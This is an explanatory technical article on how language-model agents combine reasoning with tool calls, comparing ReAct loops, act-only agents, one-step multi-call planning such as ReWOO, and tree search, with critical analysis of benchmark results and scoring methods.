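# ReAct loops, one-step multi-call prediction and tree search in language-model tool use

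## Tool calls, observations and written reasoning

A large language model takes in text and generates more text. On its own it cannot look up today's weather or send an email, and it often gets long calculations wrong. Tool use is the usual way around these limits. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result as text before writing anything further. These systems, usually called agents, now search the web, edit code and query databases.

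Researchers have combined reasoning and tool calls in several ways. In a ReAct loop (the name joins "reasoning" and "acting"), the model writes some reasoning, makes a call, reads the result and repeats. In one-step multi-call prediction, it writes every call for the task in a single generation, before any result exists. In tree search, it can try one sequence of calls, abandon it and go back to try another. These designs differ in more than one respect, so a higher score alone is not enough to tell which difference helped.

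### From tool description to observation

Terminology varies slightly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "function calling" only for tool use in which the arguments must fit a declared schema, while Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, treat "function calling" and "tool use" as synonyms. In both usages, a tool call is structured text that names a function and its arguments, and outside software executes the call.

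OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses a weather question as an example. The developer first describes the tool by giving its name (get_weather), a sentence on its purpose, and a JSON schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. This description goes into the prompt with the user's question about the weather in Paris. The model then generates a call to get_weather with "Paris" as the location. The developer's program reads the call, runs the weather lookup and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees Celsius. It adds this result, called the observation, to the context, which is the text the model reads when it generates. The model then writes an ordinary sentence giving the temperature.

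Anthropic's *How tool use works* emphasizes that the model never runs anything. The model receives a tool's schema and result but not the code that produces the result. Anthropic's servers execute some tools, such as web search, but the model still does not run them. The surrounding program runs a short loop. It sends the context to the model, executes any calls in the reply, appends the observations, and sends the longer context again. The loop normally ends when a reply contains no calls.

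A turn is one generation by the model, including any calls in it, plus the observations those calls return. A trajectory is the full record of reasoning, calls and observations for one task.

Tool descriptions take up space in the context. OpenAI bills them as input and suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn. Observations can be much longer than the descriptions, especially when a search tool returns many results. Each extra turn also adds a round trip between the model and the outside software, and much of the interest in one-step prediction and parallel calling comes from wanting to reduce these trips.

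### Reasoning in text

Chain-of-thought prompting, which is older than most tool-using agents, leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the foundation for ReAct and related methods. For example, a model asked which of two cities is warmer might write that it needs both temperatures and will start with Paris. Such text is called a thought when it comes before a tool call.

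A thought changes only the model's context. No software executes it, and it returns no observation. It can therefore help only by improving the model's later choice of calls, their arguments or its reading of the results. An act-only agent runs the same loop as ReAct without the thoughts, so it is the natural control for measuring their effect.

That control was easier to set up when models wrote thoughts only when a prompt requested them. Developers have since trained models to produce reasoning unprompted, including between tool calls, where it is called interleaved thinking. Lambert notes that some systems keep this reasoning across the calls made for one user request and usually erase it before the next request to save cost. So if an experiment removes a "Thought" line from the prompt, the model may still produce a lot of reasoning.

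### Prompted formats and native function calling

A developer can get structured calls out of a model in two ways. One is to explain the format in the prompt. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of how tool-call notation affects agents, used this method. Its system prompt contained an explanation of the format, the list of tools and a call template, and a strict parser then read the model's entire response. This method works with any model that follows instructions, but a malformed response fails.

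Native function calling relies instead on a format that the model learned in training. OpenAI inserts function descriptions into the system message in a syntax its models were trained on, and returns the calls as separate structured items. For a few common tools, such as the shell and the text editor, Anthropic also trained its models on thousands of successful trajectories that use the exact tool signatures. It reports that the models call these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

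The choice between ReAct and native calling can greatly affect a model's score, and the better format varies by model. In *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 600 tasks involving 188 tools. They ran all ten with a ReAct prompt and most of them with native calling as well. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 49.2% of the tasks with ReAct and 58.0% with native calling. Qwen3-235B completed 64.7% with ReAct, the best result in the study, but only 40.2% with native calling, where it often failed to make a necessary call and the loop ended early with a wrong answer. These models are now more than a year old and the exact scores are dated, but the 24.5-point difference within a single model is a good reason not to treat a comparison of ReAct and native calling as a test of reasoning.

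### Four separable choices

The frameworks differ in whether the model writes reasoning before a call, whether it reads results between calls, how many calls it makes per turn, and whether it can backtrack. The table gives the standard form of each design, though many published systems depart from it in some detail.

| Design | Reasoning before a call | Results read between calls | Calls per turn | Backtracking |
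|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only agent | No | Yes | One | No |
| ReAct loop | Yes | Yes | One | No |
| One-step multi-call prediction | Optional | No | All, in a single turn | No |
| Parallel tool calling | Optional | Yes, after each batch | Several | No |
| Tree search | Usually | Yes | Usually one per branch | Yes |

The second choice matters most when one call depends on another. In Lambert's example, one cinema tool searches for a film and returns its identifier, and another needs that identifier to list showtimes. An agent in a loop reads the identifier and copies it into the next call. A model that writes both calls at once doesn't have the identifier yet, so it must write a placeholder for the first call's output. Parallel calling falls in between. A model can request the weather in five cities together, because none of those calls needs another's result, and then read all five observations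 before going on.

Backtracking here means returning to an earlier point in the trajectory and continuing along a different branch, as tree-search methods do. Any agent in a loop can make a bad call, read the error and try something else, but this doesn't count as backtracking because the failed call and its observation stay in the context. Backtracking does not undo actions already taken in the world, such as sending an email.

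"One-step" prediction is also easy to confuse with "one-shot" prompting. One-shot prompting means putting one worked example in the prompt, while one-step prediction means generating all the calls at once. The two are independent, so a one-step planner may have no examples in its prompt or a dozen, and a ReAct agent with one example is one-shot but takes many steps. Anthropic, however, uses "one-shot" for a single question and answer.

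### Why two changes at once prove little

Suppose that a ReAct agent solves 60% of a set of tasks and a one-step planner that writes no reasoning solves 40%. (The figures are invented.) The agent had two advantages, its thoughts and the results it read between calls. Write S(r, o) for the score, where r is 1 if the model writes thoughts and o is 1 if it reads results between calls. The gap then splits into two parts:

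S(1,1) − S(0,0) = [S(1,1) − S(0,1)] + [S(0,1) − S(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of thoughts when results are available, and the second is the effect of results without thoughts. The middle term, S(0,1), is the score of an act-only agent. Nearly the whole gap comes from reading results if that agent solves 58%, and from thoughts if it solves 42%. The original comparison is equally consistent with both cases, and with a third in which one change lowered the score and the other raised it by more. A fuller design would also measure S(1,0), the score of a one-step planner that reasons first, because thoughts may help more when there are fresh results to think about.

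Real comparisons often change several things at once. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the ReAct prompt recorded a thought, an action and an observation in each cycle. In native mode, the models typically answered with a call straight away. GPT-4o sometimes issued several calls together, while o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to issue one. Switching GPT-4o to native mode could therefore change the call format, the written reasoning and the number of calls per turn. Its score rose from 27.8% to 30.7%, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three changes.

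### How researchers score tool use

An agent's score depends partly on the scoring method. Researchers mainly compare the predicted calls with a reference, execute the calls and check the results, or have another model judge whether the agent completed the task.

The Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) made reference matching popular. Its software parses each call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which separates the function name from the arguments, and compares this tree with the expected one. *Notation Matters* favors this method because it is deterministic and avoids the cost and variance of a model judge. Executable accuracy, as *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025) defines it, instead comes from running the generated calls and comparing their results with the expected ones.

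An item reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial port of the benchmark, shows that a call can return the right answer without matching the reference call. A user has a loaded die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call passes n=20, k=5 and p=0.6 to a binomial probability function, which returns about 0.0013. A model could instead count the rolls that are not sixes, passing k=15 and p=0.4, and get the same probability from different arguments.

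Such mismatches are common enough to distort results. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) reworded 200 BFCL requests without changing their meaning, and the AST scores of nine models fell by roughly 8 to 19% in relative terms. Mismatched argument values made up 70 to 90% of the errors, and the researchers attribute most of the decline to the scoring rather than to the models.

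One of their cases shows how the three methods can give different results for the same trajectory. The reworded request was for the humidity over the next seven days in "Miami,FL", and the models passed "Miami, FL" as the location. The call failed because the reference list included "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and even just "FL", but not "Miami, FL". The other two results are hypothetical. If the weather service can process "Miami, FL", the call returns the right forecast and passes on execution. If the agent's final reply then mentions only tomorrow's humidity, a judge that compares the reply with the request should fail it.

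A practical weakness of execution is that live services change. For this reason, *Notation Matters* left out the BFCL categories that rely on real public interfaces. Guo and colleagues included only servers that keep no state between tasks.

Judges are better suited to tasks that have several good solutions. The judge in *MCP-AgentBench*, OpenAI's o3-mini, assessed the agent's final answer using the request and a reference answer, without considering the steps the agent had taken. The main result is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks judged completed within a set limit (30 actions in that study). ToolEval, the judge associated with the tree-search method DFSDT, also produces pass rates.

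These judges often agree with humans, but the agreement figures can overstate how reliable they are. The *MCP-AgentBench* judge matched the majority of three human experts on 91.67% of 60 answers. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, but the samples were small (42 and 31 subgoals) and ambiguous cases counted as agreement. Agreement can also look better than it is when most attempts fail. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, the human judges and the model judge each passed 29 of 245 cases, but only 22 of those cases were the same, so the humans had failed nearly a quarter of the cases that the model passed.

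*OmniStepBench* (2026) used a second model to audit a judge's positive scores and threw out 143 that the evidence did not support, often because the judge had mistaken plausible reasoning for completed work. An agent that writes thoughts produces more plausible text than an act-only agent, so if the judge reads the whole trajectory, part of any apparent benefit of reasoning could come from such scoring errors.

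Lambert distinguishes pass@k, which requires at least one of k attempts to succeed, from pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 80% of the time, then with k = 4, pass@k is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and pass^k is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Tree search makes several attempts in what is counted as one trial, so to compare it fairly with a plain loop, researchers have to state how many calls each method could make.

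## ReAct: alternating thoughts, actions and observations

ReAct began as a prompting method. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a few worked examples in which a person had alternated written reasoning with actions, and the model then followed the same pattern on new tasks. They did not train the model further in their main experiments. As a control, they also ran an agent that acted without written reasoning on all four benchmarks.

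### The definition

At step t, an agent has received observations o₁ to oₜ and taken actions a₁ to aₜ₋₁. Together these form its context:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. For an act-only agent, the action comes from a set A of things the environment can carry out, such as a search. ReAct enlarges this set to

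Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. An action from L is a thought. The environment returns no observation for it, so the only change is that the context now includes the thought:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The model then chooses its next action given cₜ₊₁. It can use a thought to plan the task, pick out the relevant part of an observation, supply common knowledge or adjust a plan that has failed.

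In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, adding thoughts to the actions an agent can choose from would normally look like a bad idea. *The Second Half* (2025), an essay by Yao, illustrates the problem with a player who must pick one of two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars. The player wins half a million on average, but if someone adds infinitely many empty boxes, the expected winnings fall to nothing. Thoughts resemble the empty boxes because there are endlessly many of them and none achieves anything directly. Yao argues that they still help because a model trained on a great deal of human text has already learned which thoughts prepare for a good decision, but concedes that this explanation is incomplete. In 2022 the researchers used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights.

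How often thoughts appear depends on the task. For question answering, the examples put a thought before every action, which the paper calls dense thought. For a household game and a shopping site, where a task could take dozens of actions, the examples had sparse thoughts at important points, and the model decided when to write one. In those two environments, the model wrote each thought as a "think" action, and the software returned "OK", which gave the model no new information.

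### One question in five actions

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The model received only the question and could take three actions. Search[entity] returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or a list of similar titles if there was no such page. Lookup[string] returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, much like the find function in a browser. Finish[answer] ended the task.

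One of the human-written examples in the prompt is a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. The search returns a sentence describing the orogeny as an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado. The second thought is that this sentence doesn't mention the eastern sector, and a lookup of "eastern sector" then returns a sentence naming the High Plains. The third thought is about the High Plains, but the search returns a page that lists two regions with that name. The fourth thought is to use the one in the United States, and the next search gives a rise in elevation from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The last thought is that this range is the answer, and the finish action submits it.

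The act-only version of this example contains the same five actions and the same observations, but it doesn't explain why a lookup follows the first search or why the third search needs a more specific title. A model that reads this version has to infer those reasons.

### Small differences in question answering

Yao and colleagues used six such examples for HotpotQA and three for Fever, a benchmark where the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. They made the comparison prompts by deleting parts of the ReAct examples. Removing the thoughts gave the act-only prompt, removing the actions and observations gave chain-of-thought, and removing all three left a plain question and answer. The four prompts form a two-by-two design that varies whether the model writes thoughts and whether it has access to Wikipedia at all, so it doesn't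 isolate the effect of seeing results between calls.

| | HotpotQA, no thoughts | HotpotQA, thoughts | Fever, no thoughts | Fever, thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Wikipedia | 28.7 | 29.4 (chain-of-thought) | 57.1 | 56.3 (chain-of-thought) |
| Wikipedia | 25.7 (act-only) | 27.4 (ReAct) | 58.9 (act-only) | 60.9 (ReAct) |

The HotpotQA figures are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, and the Fever figures are accuracy. When the model could use Wikipedia, adding thoughts raised its score by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on Fever. Without Wikipedia, thoughts raised the HotpotQA score by 0.7 points and lowered Fever accuracy by 0.8 points. Thoughts were slightly more useful when the model had observations to reason about, which fits the "synergy" in the paper's title.

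However, these differences are too small to be strong evidence. In an appendix, ReAct with the same model scored 29.4 on a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions. That is 2.0 points above its main result, a larger gap than its lead over the act-only agent. A score near 28% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points.

When the model wrote thoughts, access to Wikipedia raised its score on Fever by 4.6 points and lowered its score on HotpotQA by 2.0. Yao and colleagues explain the Fever gain by noting that a true claim and a false one may differ only slightly, so exact facts matter. One Fever claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain-of-thought, the model accepted the claim from memory. With ReAct, it searched for the film, wrote in a thought that the page gave 2007, and rejected the claim. The act-only agent, which wrote no thoughts, ran the same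 search but still accepted the claim.

On HotpotQA, the search tool caused part of the trouble. The researchers had deliberately made it weaker than existing retrieval systems so that the model would have to reason about what to look up.

### Different errors, similar scores

To find out why ReAct and chain-of-thought scored so similarly on HotpotQA, the researchers sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories from each method and labeled them by hand.

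| | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of correct answers** | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Share of incorrect answers** | | |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Unhelpful search result | 23% | n/a |
| Hallucination | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, different wording from the label | 29% | 28% |

(ReAct's failure percentages are odd numbers, which exactly 50 trajectories can't produce, so the count behind that column must have been different.)

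Both methods failed on roughly 70% of questions. Scaling the failure shares by that rate suggests that reasoning errors caused failures on about 34% of all questions for ReAct and 11% for chain-of-thought, while hallucinations caused failures on about 40% for chain-of-thought. Looking things up largely removed invented facts, but ReAct made more errors of other kinds.

In many of ReAct's reasoning errors, the model got stuck in a loop, repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Other errors were bad plans. For example, one question asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared in *Hairspray* alongside nine named performers. ReAct began searching for the performers one at a time, although it was limited to seven steps.

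The last row of the table shows that exact matching understates both methods. In one case the model answered "Psych" and was marked wrong because the label was "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama". In another, the label gave an outdated size for a hotel, and ReAct found the newer figure.

Because ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting failed differently, the researchers combined ReAct with self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought (21 here) and takes the most common answer. They tried two orders. In the first, they ran ReAct and switched to self-consistency if there was no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever. In the second, they ran self-consistency and switched to ReAct if fewer than half of the samples agreed on an answer. Starting with ReAct was best on HotpotQA, with a score of 35.1, and starting with self-consistency was best on Fever, with 64.6.

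Self-consistency alone scored 33.4 on HotpotQA and 60.4 on Fever. Voting without tools therefore achieved most of the improvement over plain ReAct on HotpotQA, and tools added much to it only on Fever. The combinations, however, matched the 21-sample result with only three to five samples. Even the best of them scored far below specialized systems trained on each benchmark, which had reached 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on Fever.

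### Larger gains in longer tasks

The evidence that thoughts help is much stronger in the other two benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with goals such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. A house can have more than 50 locations, and a game can take an expert more than 50 steps. WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, in which the agent must buy an item that fits a written request.

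| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld, best run | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 71 | 40.0 |
| ReAct with restricted thoughts | 53 | n/a |
| Imitation learning | 37 | 29.1 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | n/a | 28.7 |
| Human experts | n/a | 59.6 |

The paper shows an act-only and a ReAct trajectory for the same knife game. The act-only agent picked up the knife, went to a countertop and tried to clean the knife with a sink that was somewhere else. The game returned a message that nothing happened. The agent then circled among three countertops, repeating commands that had already failed. The ReAct agent wrote, after picking up the knife, that it next needed to go to the sink, and it finished the task. That thought helped by stating the next subgoal just before the model had to act on it, even though it added no new information, since the goal and the knife were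 already in the context.

The scores by type of task partly fit this explanation. In a comparison of best results, thoughts added 16 points in games that involved cleaning an object, 22 in heating games and 19 in cooling games. All three have an extra step between finding the object and putting it down. Thoughts added only 4 points in simple pick-and-place games. But they added nothing when the agent had to place two objects, where keeping track of progress should also matter, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

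The ALFWorld figures in the table come from the best of six runs, each with a different pair of worked examples. ReAct averaged 57% across its six runs and scored 48% in the worst. Comparing ReAct with the act-only agent on matching prompts is fairer. ReAct's success rate was higher in all six pairs, by 33% to 90% in relative terms and by 62% on average, which would put the act-only average at around 35%. The true advantage might be larger, because the act-only prompt printed for the cleaning task still contains one thought, apparently by mistake.

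ReAct's 34-point lead over BUTLER, the imitation-learning system, is less informative because it reflects both the benefit of thoughts and the use of a far more capable model. BUTLER was trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task but lacked PaLM's general knowledge. The researchers also mention a fine-tuned GPT-2 that did much better than BUTLER, but they left it out of the comparison because it was trained on all the task types together.

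A further experiment tested whether any kind of written thought would work as well. It copied the style of Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics system, by limiting thoughts to breaking down the current goal and restating the current subgoal. The model could no longer write that a subgoal was finished, work out the next one or reason about where an object was likely to be. The best run's success rate fell from 71% to 53%. In the knife game, this agent wrote that it needed "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, put it on the countertop without washing it and repeated the same command. The content of thoughts probably matters, but the restricted thoughts were also much more frequent, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

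On WebShop, ReAct beat the act-only agent by 9.9 points. With 500 test requests, that lead is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under $50. The act-only agent clicked on the first result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85, and bought it. The ReAct agent first wrote down how each result differed from the request, then opened a different product and found the right flavor and size among its options.

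GPT-3 did better than PaLM with the same method, scoring 78.4% on ALFWorld and 30.8 on the HotpotQA sample, though the researchers report no act-only run for GPT-3. Critics have since argued that the close resemblance between the prompt's examples and the test tasks explains much of ReAct's gain.

### Why fine-tuning reversed the ranking

When Yao and colleagues prompted smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, ReAct came last of the four methods, behind even a plain question-and-answer prompt. After they fine-tuned the same models on 3,000 trajectories with correct answers, ReAct came first. The 8B model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat every prompting method on the 540B model.

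The researchers attribute the poor start to a small model's difficulty in learning both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples. It has to learn the format of the calls, what to write in a thought and how to use an observation from six trajectories in its context, whereas training provided thousands.

The researchers think ReAct finished strongly because fine-tuning on searches teaches a model a procedure it can reuse. They say that fine-tuning on questions and answers, with or without a chain of thought, mostly teaches a model to memorize facts, which rarely help with new questions. Consistent with this, the ReAct and act-only models kept improving through 4,000 training steps, while the question-and-answer models soon got worse, so the researchers stopped training them after 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

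Fine-tuned act-only models also did far better than the two methods without tools, so a good part of the improvement came from learning to search. Only ReAct's lead over the act-only models can be due to thoughts.

Yao and Cao (2022), in a blog post also titled *ReAct*, explain that the prompted 540B model generated the small models' training trajectories and that the team kept the successful ones. A trajectory counted as successful if its answer was correct, even if its reasoning was not. According to the hand labels, about 6% of ReAct's correct answers relied on hallucinated content. Hu and colleagues describe a later method, FireAct, which substantially improved smaller open models by fine-tuning them on trajectories that mixed reasoning and actions.

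### Groundedness, flexibility and interpretability

Yao and colleagues also claim that ReAct's reasoning is more grounded in facts, that the method is flexible and robust, and that people can inspect and correct it. Their data support some of these claims better than others.

The evidence for groundedness is good, at least relative to chain-of-thought. ReAct had fewer hallucinations among both its correct and its incorrect answers. A sample of about 50 ReAct failures contained no hallucinations, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the printed trajectories include some unsupported thoughts. The loop lets the model ground its thoughts in a source but doesn't require it to. Asked whether the board game *San Marco* or *About Time* came out first, the agent searched for San Marco and got a district of Venice, then searched for About Time and got nothing. Neither search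 returned anything about board games, but the agent wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film and concluded that *San Marco* came first, which matched the label.

ReAct's design was flexible enough to work for question answering, fact checking, a game and a store, each with its own set of actions. It is less flexible within a single task. The researchers attribute its higher rate of reasoning errors on HotpotQA to the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which leaves the model less freedom in how it reasons. The claim that ReAct is robust to the choice of prompt is harder to accept, because its success rate on ALFWorld ranged from 48% to 71% depending on which two examples the prompt contained and in what order. It did keep its advantage over the act-only agent across prompts.

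The most interesting evidence about interpretability comes from an experiment in editing thoughts. An ALFWorld agent was failing because of a hallucinated thought. After a person deleted the false sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. This shows that the actions depended on the written thoughts in at least one case, and a person couldn't correct an act-only agent in the same way. The researchers left systematic study for future work.

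In the banana chips trajectory, by contrast, the agent's action did not match its thought. Just before buying, the agent wrote that the product had the option "0.53 ounce (pack of 6)" and seemed good to buy. It then selected the pack of 16, which was correct. Anyone relying on its thoughts would have expected it to buy the wrong pack. Thoughts help predict an agent's actions, but they don't fully record how it chooses them.

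### What current agent loops have kept

The basic loop has changed little. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the same cycle of calls and observations repeats until the model writes a message to the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). *ReAct Agent*, a page in UK AISI's documentation for its Inspect evaluation software, describes ReAct as the most common agent architecture and the baseline for judging more complicated ones, and says that beating this baseline across diverse tasks can be surprisingly hard. In Inspect's version, the model calls a submit tool when it is done, which corresponds to the finish action.

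Most of the details around the loop have changed since the ReAct paper. LangChain's *Agentic concepts*, a guide to the company's LangGraph agent software, describes an agent named after the paper but lists several differences, starting with its use of tool calling. A copy of the guide titled *Agent architectures* gives more of the list: tools can now take several inputs, the model can call several tools at once, and by default the agent does not prompt the model for an explicit thought, because newer models need one less. LangChain still offers the older version that works through a text prompt, but its *create_react_agent* reference page warns that this version is not well suited to production.

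Trajectories have also become much longer. The original agents had five to seven steps for a question, whereas Bolin notes that Codex may make hundreds of calls for one request. The full record can then exceed the amount of text the model can read, so Codex replaces it with a shorter version once it passes a set length. After this compaction, the context no longer fits the 2022 definition, in which it contains every earlier action and observation.

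Thoughts have changed more than actions or observations. Codex relies on the model's trained reasoning and sends it back to the model in later requests as encrypted content with a readable summary. The model can still build on its earlier reasoning, but a user sees only the summary and can't edit the reasoning the way the researchers did in ALFWorld.

Some research systems stay closer to the original ReAct format. *LiteResearcher* (2026), which trains a web research agent by reinforcement learning, defines each step as a thought given the history, then an action given the history and that thought. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses the same sequence but marks the parts with tags. The benchmark *CausalGame* (2026) goes further by instructing the model before every turn to explain what it observed, its hypothesis and why it is taking the next action.

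Agents called "ReAct" therefore no longer always write thoughts. *CausalGame* requires them, but a LangGraph agent with default settings may write none if its model wasn't trained to reason before making tool calls. Such an agent would be closer to the act-only control in the original experiments.

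## Predicting all the calls in one step

Unlike a ReAct agent, a one-step planner has only the user's query and the tool descriptions to work from. In the notation of Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, a solution is a graph, so one-step prediction is a mapping from a query x and a tool list T to that graph:

(x, T) → G = (C, E)

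C is the set of calls c₁ to c_K, each made up of a function and its arguments. E is the set of dependencies, and it contains the pair (cᵢ, cⱼ) if call cⱼ needs the output of cᵢ. No call can depend on itself, even indirectly. An argument of a later call has the form

aⱼ = φⱼ(x, oᵢ, …)

where oᵢ is the observation from an earlier call and φⱼ is a rule for using it. The model writes the rule before oᵢ exists, and ordinary software applies it later. Usually the rule is just to copy the earlier result into the argument.

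### Four ways to write a plan

| Form | What the model writes | What a result can change |
|---|---|---|
| List of independent calls | Calls with every argument filled in | Nothing |
| Nested list | Labeled calls, with placeholders for earlier outputs | The values of later arguments |
| Dependency graph with a scheduler | The same, for software that runs calls in parallel | Later arguments and when each call starts |
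| Program | Code that calls tools as functions | Later arguments, which calls run and how many times |

Many tasks on the Berkeley leaderboard need only independent calls. One request is to play Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and Maroon 5 for 15 minutes on Spotify. The answer is two calls to the same function, and E is empty. The model has to infer the number of calls and match each artist with the right duration, but it needs no placeholders.

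A nested list and a dependency graph contain the same information, because each placeholder shows which earlier call it depends on. They differ in how the software runs them. Popescu and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers between 6 and 34 that are divisible by 5. One call adds 4 to 6 to get 10, another subtracts 4 from 34 to get 30, a third adds these results, and a fourth halves the sum to get 20. Simple software would run the four calls in order, while a scheduler would run the first two together and finish in three rounds.

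### A painted circle in four calls

Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *NESTFUL*, collected more than 1,800 tasks in which some calls use the outputs of others. In one, an artist wants to paint a circle on a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The circle should cover half the poster, and the model must find its radius. The reference solution has four calls:

| Label | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
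| var_0 | square_area(3.4) | 11.56 |
| var_1 | divide(var_0, 2) | 5.78 |
| var_2 | divide(var_1, pi) | 1.8398 |
| var_3 | sqrt(var_2) | 1.3564 |

In the full format, the first argument of the second call is a placeholder containing the label var_0 and its output field, "result". When square_area returns 11.56, the software replaces the placeholder with that number and runs the division. It passes 5.78 to the next call in the same way, and continues until sqrt returns the radius, 1.3564 feet.

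The model can write all four calls without reading any result because the method doesn't depend on the numbers. For a poster with side s, the radius is r = √(s²/2π). If the side were 5 feet, only the argument of the first call would change. A ReAct agent would read 11.56 only to copy it into the next call. In the question about the Colorado orogeny, by contrast, the model couldn't know that it would have to choose between two regions called the High Plains until a search returned a page listing both.

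The labels are necessary because the solution calls `divide` twice, so the function's name alone doesn't identify a result. Basu and colleagues found that models struggled to assign labels and to pass the right label and output field to later calls, even with worked examples in the prompt. One wrong reference can spoil every call that depends on it, and a one-step planner can't use the error message to correct it.

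### ReWOO: a planner, workers and a solver

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, compared this kind of planning with ReAct. The name stands for "reasoning without observation". One of their questions asks whether this year's Speaker of the House (in 2023) is older than last year's, and ReWOO would answer it in three stages:

1. The planner, a language model, writes a series of steps, each with a sentence of reasoning and a labeled tool call. It might search the 2023 State of the Union address for the current Speaker (#E1), search Google for the previous one (#E2), and ask another language model to compare the ages of #E1 and #E2 (#E3).
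2. The workers run these calls and replace each label with the evidence it stands for.
3. The solver, also a language model, reads the question, the plan and all the evidence, and writes the answer. Its prompt tells it to use the evidence "with caution", which improved the results.

The planner's sentences are thoughts, so ReWOO is close to the S(1,0) condition, a one-step planner that reasons first. It isn't a pure case because one of its tools is a language model. That tool can, for example, extract someone's age from an earlier search result, but it can't add a call or change the plan.

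With GPT-3.5, ReWOO scored slightly higher than ReAct on all six public benchmarks and used fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

| Benchmark | ReAct accuracy (%) | ReWOO accuracy (%) | Best without tools (%) | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA | 59.4 | 66.6 | 80.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
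| GSM8K | 62.0 | 62.4 | 67.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| PhysicsQuestions | 64.1 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 58.6 | 61.3 | 68.0 | 1,720 | 854 |

Across the six benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct, mostly because ReAct sends its examples and history to the model again on every turn. Xu and colleagues report an average absolute accuracy gain of 4.4%, but their figures give 2.6 percentage points, and 4.4% is close to the relative gain. On PhysicsQuestions, which has 53 questions, the difference is a single answer. On HotpotQA, ReWOO scored higher when GPT-4 judged the answers, but ReAct had more exact matches, 32.2% to 30.4%. Only the TriviaQA gap is clearly larger than chance, and there the model did far better with no tools. The safest reading is that, on these tasks, choosing every call without seeing earlier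 results reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy little, if at all.

The researchers were surprised that ReWOO did better, so they labeled 100 HotpotQA failures from each method, allowing more than one label per failure. Bad reasoning appeared in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct often switched from one tool to another and back again, and 18 of its failures reached GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens, while none of ReWOO's did. ReWOO had more trouble with unhelpful search results (29 failures to 20) and with drawing the right answer from good evidence (11 to 3). Typically, it planned to extract a fact such as a person's age from a Wikipedia result that turned out not to include it. Some of ReAct's disadvantage therefore came from repetitive behavior and a short context limit, which are both less of a problem for current models.

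In another test on HotpotQA, the researchers made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 0, and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. The researchers conclude that ReWOO is relatively robust to tool failure. But the tools returned no evidence, so ReWOO's correct answers must have come from what the model already knew. The same model scored 37.8% without tools. The test mainly shows that ReWOO's solver still answered, while ReAct usually kept searching. Answering anyway isn't clearly an advantage where a wrong answer is worse than none.

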